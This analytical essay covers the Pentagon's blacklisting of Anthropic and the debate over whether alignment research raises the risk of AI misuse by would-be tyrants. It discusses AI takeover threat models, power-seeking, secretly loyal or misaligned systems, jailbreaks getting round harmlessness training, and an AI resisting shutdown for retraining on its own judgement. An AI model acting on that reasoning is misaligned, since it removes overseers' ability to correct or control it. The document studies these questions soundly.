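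The Pentagon's worry about a supplier's influence resembles a ruler's worry about the "digital praetorians", the engineers he depends on. An elected government has good reason to avoid relying on a contractor's goodwill for its weapons. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (2026), Leslie Eastman, who writes for a conservative legal blog, says the Pentagon's central point is that it need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. That would justify ending the contract, but it is a weaker reason for stopping other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

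On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they are hostile (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The September ruling still stood in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, which is a small sample for a forecast.

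### Which side the free-speech groups took

Several prominent free-speech organisations backed Anthropic. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) filed a joint brief in California with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute, the technology coalition Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. They argued that people at Anthropic expressed their values when they decided what Claude would and would not do, so the government could not demand changes. They also said the Pentagon had openly punished the company for publicly criticising it. The brief quotes FIRE's head, Greg Lukianoff, describing Claude as a system "in the middle of human inquiry". Andreessen gives much the same reason for fearing political control of AI.

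Other groups took the same side for different reasons. The ACLU and the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the appeals court about forcing AI companies to deploy their tools for mass domestic surveillance. The Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, argued more narrowly in its *Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon's power over supply chains deserves respect, but that Congress had defined supply-chain risk in technical terms and set procedures for using that power.

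Sacks was still in the White House at the time of the designation and had already publicly attacked Anthropic. Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* reports that he accused the company of backing "woke AI". That complaint about Anthropic's politics does not settle whether a government should be able to blacklist a company that refuses to help it watch its citizens. By the reasoning Sacks later used against Sanders, it should not, because officials who can do this have much of the power over AI companies that he feared ownership would give them.

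The dispute fits neither camp's theory well. The government used a 2018 procurement law, not an AI safety law, to get safety limits removed. That weakens the claim that state control will come mainly through safety regulation. But it also supports the critics' general point that officials will use a power for purposes it wasn't meant for, which is a reason to draft any new oversight law narrowly.

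FIRE's argument could also cause trouble for safety researchers. If a company's choices about what its model refuses are protected speech, the Constitution protects Google's odd historical pictures as well as Anthropic's refusal to assist with surveillance. That protection might extend to a company that trains its model to refuse nothing. A court that fully accepted the argument could make it harder for Congress to require Forethought's recommended rules against helping with coups.

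Forethought hoped that a leader would find it difficult to remove terms of service from government contracts on his own, at least if companies enforced them technically. But the Pentagon could still order Claude removed from its systems, even though it could not remove Claude's limits. Forethought also recommends buying from several suppliers so that nobody can plant a secret loyalty throughout an army's AI systems, but this makes it easier to drop a supplier that refuses. A law against mass domestic surveillance would bind the government whichever company it bought from, and Congress could pass one without giving any official a say over what chatbots tell the public.

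## Are state misuse and misalignment rival or complementary worries?

A law against mass surveillance restrains a government whose AI works as directed. Much of safety research tries to make AI work as directed, and success could greatly help an authoritarian ruler, since an unreliable drone army would be of little use.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) presents the two worries as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), hypothetical AI that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual work. Power and resources would help a misaligned AGI achieve almost any goal, an idea safety researchers call instrumental convergence, so it would have a reason to take control from humans. If the AGI instead does as it is told, the people giving the orders can dominate everyone else. They could seize power covertly, or manipulate a population into welcoming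 them as leaders. A misaligned system would probably spoil such a scheme, because the plotters need the AI to faithfully carry out each of the many steps in a takeover.

Some philosophers doubt that AI would have much reason to seize power, because it might achieve more by working directly on its goal and because fighting humanity has drawbacks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that these drawbacks would be small for a system far more capable than people. They add that it could both seize power and work directly on its goal, just as many people exercise even though they need water more urgently. Extra power would also remain useful for a goal with no natural limit, such as maximising pleasure, in a way that it would not for a goal like having fun tonight.

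Another doubt is that training might give an AI a bundle of habits, each triggered by certain situations, rather than one overriding goal. The two authors answer that an AGI would need to plan, and a planner would notice that power is useful. They add that even habits could include grabbing power if training rewarded it. They accept that a system with limited goals, or one that runs on habit, may be less dangerous, and they call the takeover argument credible but not established.

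On misuse, the philosopher Simon Friederich points out that a completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want. That is true almost by definition if alignment is meant narrowly. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that developers could try to align AI with everyone's interests, which would leave no outsiders for it to harm. They also distinguish an AI whose goals match a ruler's today from one whose goals change as his do. The second is less likely to turn on him and much more useful for a long campaign of repression.

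### Which techniques help a tyrant

Most chatbots learn how to behave from feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a separate model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer uses that model's scores to train the chatbot. Constitutional AI, a variant, gets the feedback from a language model instead of people. Companies use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

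Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including people with terrible aims. Harmlessness training makes it less useful to those people, but users keep finding prompts that get round this training, and a little further training can overwrite it. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out, the researchers who introduced constitutional AI conceded in 2022 that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

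In representation engineering, researchers identify the activity inside a model that goes with honesty, for instance, and insert it to make the model more honest. They can use the same method to make a model less honest or more inclined to seek power. It requires access to the model's internals, so for now only the developer can do it unless the model is open or somebody steals it. That restriction offers little protection if the developer is the one plotting, or if a dictator can give the developer orders.

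Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it meets unusual or hostile inputs, because it does not steer the model towards anyone's goals. They also suggest AI control, which means containing and monitoring AI in case it is working against its developers. Beyond technical work, they favour slowing the race between developers and having third parties assess risks before a release, since neither seems to lower one danger by raising the other. They conclude that several current alignment techniques probably do increase misuse risk, but that this is due to those techniques and the society using them rather than to the idea of alignment, and that other methods might avoid it.

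Their argument is less damaging to safety research than it first appears. Companies would teach AI to follow instructions anyway, because customers want that. Safety researchers mainly add assurance that an obedient system has no hidden goal. But a cautious dictator would want that assurance before replacing his soldiers with AI, so safety research could still help him a little.

Amodei sees a different conflict, between taking the time to build AI carefully and keeping democracies ahead of autocracies. A democracy that spends an extra year checking its AI systems for hidden goals might lose its lead to a government that skips the search. If it hurries to keep its lead, it might deploy a system it does not understand. No choice of technique removes this conflict, though an agreement by both sides to slow down would ease it.

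### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how large the tradeoff would have to be before alignment work did more harm than good. Let *m* be the chance of AI takeover, and *c* the chance that a few people seize power if alignment succeeds. Let *T* be the harm of an AI takeover and *H* the harm of a human one. Then:

expected harm = *m* × *T* + (1 − *m*) × *c* × *H*

This example uses Torges's estimate of 0.23 for *c* and invented values for *m*, and it assumes that both kinds of takeover are equally bad, so *T* = *H* = 1. If *m* starts at 0.3, the expected harm is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.23 = 0.461. If alignment research cuts *m* to 0.1, the expected harm falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.23 = 0.307.

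The human part of the total rises from 0.161 to 0.207 because more of the possible futures contain working AI that someone could abuse. So alignment work shifts some risk from machines to people, but it removes more than four times as much risk as it adds. With *c* fixed at 0.23, alignment work does net harm only if a human takeover is more than about 4.3 times as bad as an AI takeover (1 ÷ 0.23).

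The model's weakness is that it treats *c*, the chance of a human power grab if alignment succeeds, as fixed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry that better techniques for directing AI would raise it. In this example, *c* would have to rise from 0.23 to about 0.40 to cancel the benefit. Safety research seems unlikely to cause such a large increase, since commercial pressure already pushes companies to make AI obedient, but it could if it persuaded armies to hand control of their weapons to AI much sooner.

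### Whether a human takeover would be worse

The assumption that *T* equals *H* is also open to question. In January 2025, Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that rule by AI might be less bad than rule by humans who seize power. He reasoned that evolution and ordinary life often reward people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers reward AI for appearing kind and honest and can monitor it far more closely than society monitors a child. He also thought the chatbots of the time were already nicer than most humans.

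An AI that seizes power is atypical, since something must have gone badly wrong in its training. Davidson thinks the failure might be narrow, with developers giving a system decent values but failing to stop it from taking power to pursue them. A person who seizes absolute power, by contrast, is likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and may also be vengeful or sadistic. Davidson also expects a ruling AI to make fewer disastrous blunders than a human ruler, unless the human takes advice from AI.

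Davidson leaned towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover, despite giving a good reason to doubt it. Developers increasingly train AI on tasks such as software engineering, where automatic scoring rewards completing the task. That could produce drives towards efficiency and problem-solving that have little to do with kindness, and an AI with those drives might fill the future with things no human would value.

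Readers in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* were less sure. One replied that networks trained by reinforcement routinely learn goals different from the intended ones. For example, researchers found that a system meant to spot tumours in medical images had learnt to spot rulers instead. The reader expected mistaken goals to be harder to recognise in more complex systems. The reader also thought AI takeover was much more likely than human takeover to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead. A tyranny that left survivors might eventually give way to something better.

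Another reader objected that nobody has ever held this kind of power. Even Hitler needed his followers' cooperation. A ruler who could replace people with AI might kill nearly all of them, or keep a large population alive but almost powerless. This fits Amodei's point about what restrains existing dictators, so history is probably too reassuring a guide to a human takeover.

None of this settles which outcome is worse, but alignment work can be worthwhile even if Davidson is right. He says AI takeover might be less bad than human takeover, which is a much weaker claim than saying it would be less than a quarter as bad. Someone who mainly fears a sadist with absolute power could think the difference is that large, because some fates are worse than extinction. But this would count against alignment work in general only if such rulers were common among the people who might seize power.

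### How a coup could lead to an AI takeover

The formula also counts a human takeover and an AI takeover as separate events. Davidson describes them as almost the same story. In both, someone builds superhuman AI and the AI seizes power, either for itself because it is misaligned or for a small group that controls it. An AI secretly loyal to a chief executive and an AI with a secret goal of its own would behave alike during testing and wait for a chance to act.

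Someone who thinks AI takeover is far worse than rule by a clique might even be tempted to welcome a coup. Suppose that rule by a clique is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, and that a coup would end the race that makes AI takeover likely. With the figures from the worked example, the expected harm would be 0.1 from a certain coup and about 0.32 from continuing the race with a 30% chance of AI takeover.

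The coup might not end the danger of AI takeover. Most people would oppose the coup, so the leader would have few people he could use to check what his AI was doing. He would have to put it in charge of weapons, communications and the hunt for opponents, and trust it to hand the power back. That would give a misaligned system a very good opportunity to seize power. If the AI did hand power back, that would be some evidence that alignment was working, in which case AI takeover was less likely to begin with and the coup had prevented less than it seemed to. The evidence would not be conclusive, because a misaligned AI might keep a human leader in place for as long as he was useful, for example in dealing with foreign governments, and get rid of him later.

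In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) extends the argument to governments that are not planning a coup. She expects every country's armed forces eventually to depend completely on AI for protection against everyone else's AI. Developers are likely to train these systems in broadly similar ways, so the same faults could appear on both sides. If the systems running the American and Chinese militaries were both badly misaligned, they might cooperate to remove both governments even if their goals differed, in which case a balance of power between the countries would protect neither.

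That scenario is quite speculative, because it requires severe misalignment in two places and a way for the systems to strike a deal. But the dependence would be dangerous even without that scenario. The leading AI companies were months apart when Cotra wrote in June 2026, but that gap could become an enormous lead once AI does most of the research. If one company's AI got far enough ahead, nothing else could defend against it, and people would be relying, in her example, on Claude to protect them from Claude. If the company had trained that AI to follow its chief executive, the army would also be relying on that executive.

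Keeping several companies evenly matched would help prevent this, but Cotra points out that a tighter race leaves each of them less time for safety. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train models to obey the law rather than the company. Both rules would need an outside body to check compliance. The sales rule should appeal to the critics, since it would spread access without letting officials choose who gets it. But it would also give powerful models to the governments the critics worry about.

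Some safeguards seem to reduce both dangers. An audit for hidden goals could catch a misaligned AI or a secretly loyal one. Better security makes it harder for an insider to tamper with training or for a dictator's spies to steal a model. Monitoring can pick up suspicious behaviour whether or not a human ordered it. These safeguards give censorship critics and AI safety researchers a stronger reason to cooperate than the claim that all alignment work helps everyone.

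But audits can be misused too. An inspector who can tell whether a model is secretly loyal to its maker might also be able to tell whether it would refuse an illegal order from the president, and a would-be autocrat could use that information to choose a supplier.

### Obedience and refusal

The hardest conflict between the two worries is over how an AI should respond to a tyrant's orders. An AI that obeys every order helps him, while one that refuses on its own judgement might stop him but might also refuse when decent people try to fix it.

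Suppose two people claim to be president after a disputed election. One orders the army's AI to clear protesters from the capital, and the other orders its engineers to switch it off for retraining. A perfectly obedient system will serve whichever claimant its controls recognise. A system that acts on its own view of legitimacy might decide that the retraining is part of a coup and resist it. That saves the country if the system is right, but a mistaken or misaligned system could give the same reason for resisting, and nobody outside can easily tell the difference.

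Safety researchers call an AI corrigible if people can correct it from outside. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people who can correct an AI can also repurpose it, for good or bad purposes. They think a superhuman AI that really wanted to resist misuse would mostly succeed. They fear that developers will only partly succeed in building such an AI, and will produce one that is reliable enough to carry out a long plan but too easily persuaded to drop its objections.

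Anthropic and OpenAI have published their own answers. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model to have, and compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, the constitution tells Claude to refuse "actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic itself makes the request. This instruction applies to the chief executive in Forethought's coup scenario as well as to a head of state.

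OpenAI puts more weight on the chain of command. Its *Model Spec* (2025) lists red lines that rule out using its models for persecution, mass surveillance, or eroding participation in civic processes. The red lines also include the principle that humanity should control how AI is used. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI) says the new version rests on five values, the first being faithfulness to human intent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the red lines did not change. A new section tells the model to support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and to report signs of misalignment.

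The companies also differ over how far a model should rely on its own idea of the good. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. The October revision warns against a model that "privately decides" what future society should choose. Mowshowitz contrasts these rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, and thinks the gap has widened.

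Anthropic's approach is stronger against a coup because it addresses the model directly and names the company as a possible offender. Several of OpenAI's red lines are promises about what the company will allow, and these offer less protection if the company's leaders are the plotters. OpenAI's approach is stronger when the model's own judgement has gone wrong. The two approaches differ in emphasis, since a model trained on either document should refuse some orders. Whoever controls the training can also rewrite either document.

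An AI can refuse to fire on a crowd without resisting its operators if they turn it off. A tyrant could then replace it with an obedient one, but that takes time he may not have. Coup plotters depend on looking like winners from the start, which would be difficult if their AI army refused orders on the first morning. But a legitimate government could lose its defences the same way if the AI misjudged an order. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistake together, whereas human soldiers usually disagree.

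Cotra suggests that AI should obey the law, which avoids asking it to judge legitimacy. This works well if the law is good and the courts are independent. But Chinese models already refuse to help people organise petitions, probably in part because of Chinese law. A leader who takes control of the legislature could legally get the same result elsewhere. A reader who replied to Cotra thought governments were more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, which would give the executive great control over what their models value. Sacks gave much the same warning when he opposed public ownership.

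Rules for chatbots may not cover the systems that matter most. The current web version of Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* applies to its mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. An AI that replaces soldiers would almost certainly be a specialised model, and the government buying it would have a large say in which orders it could refuse.
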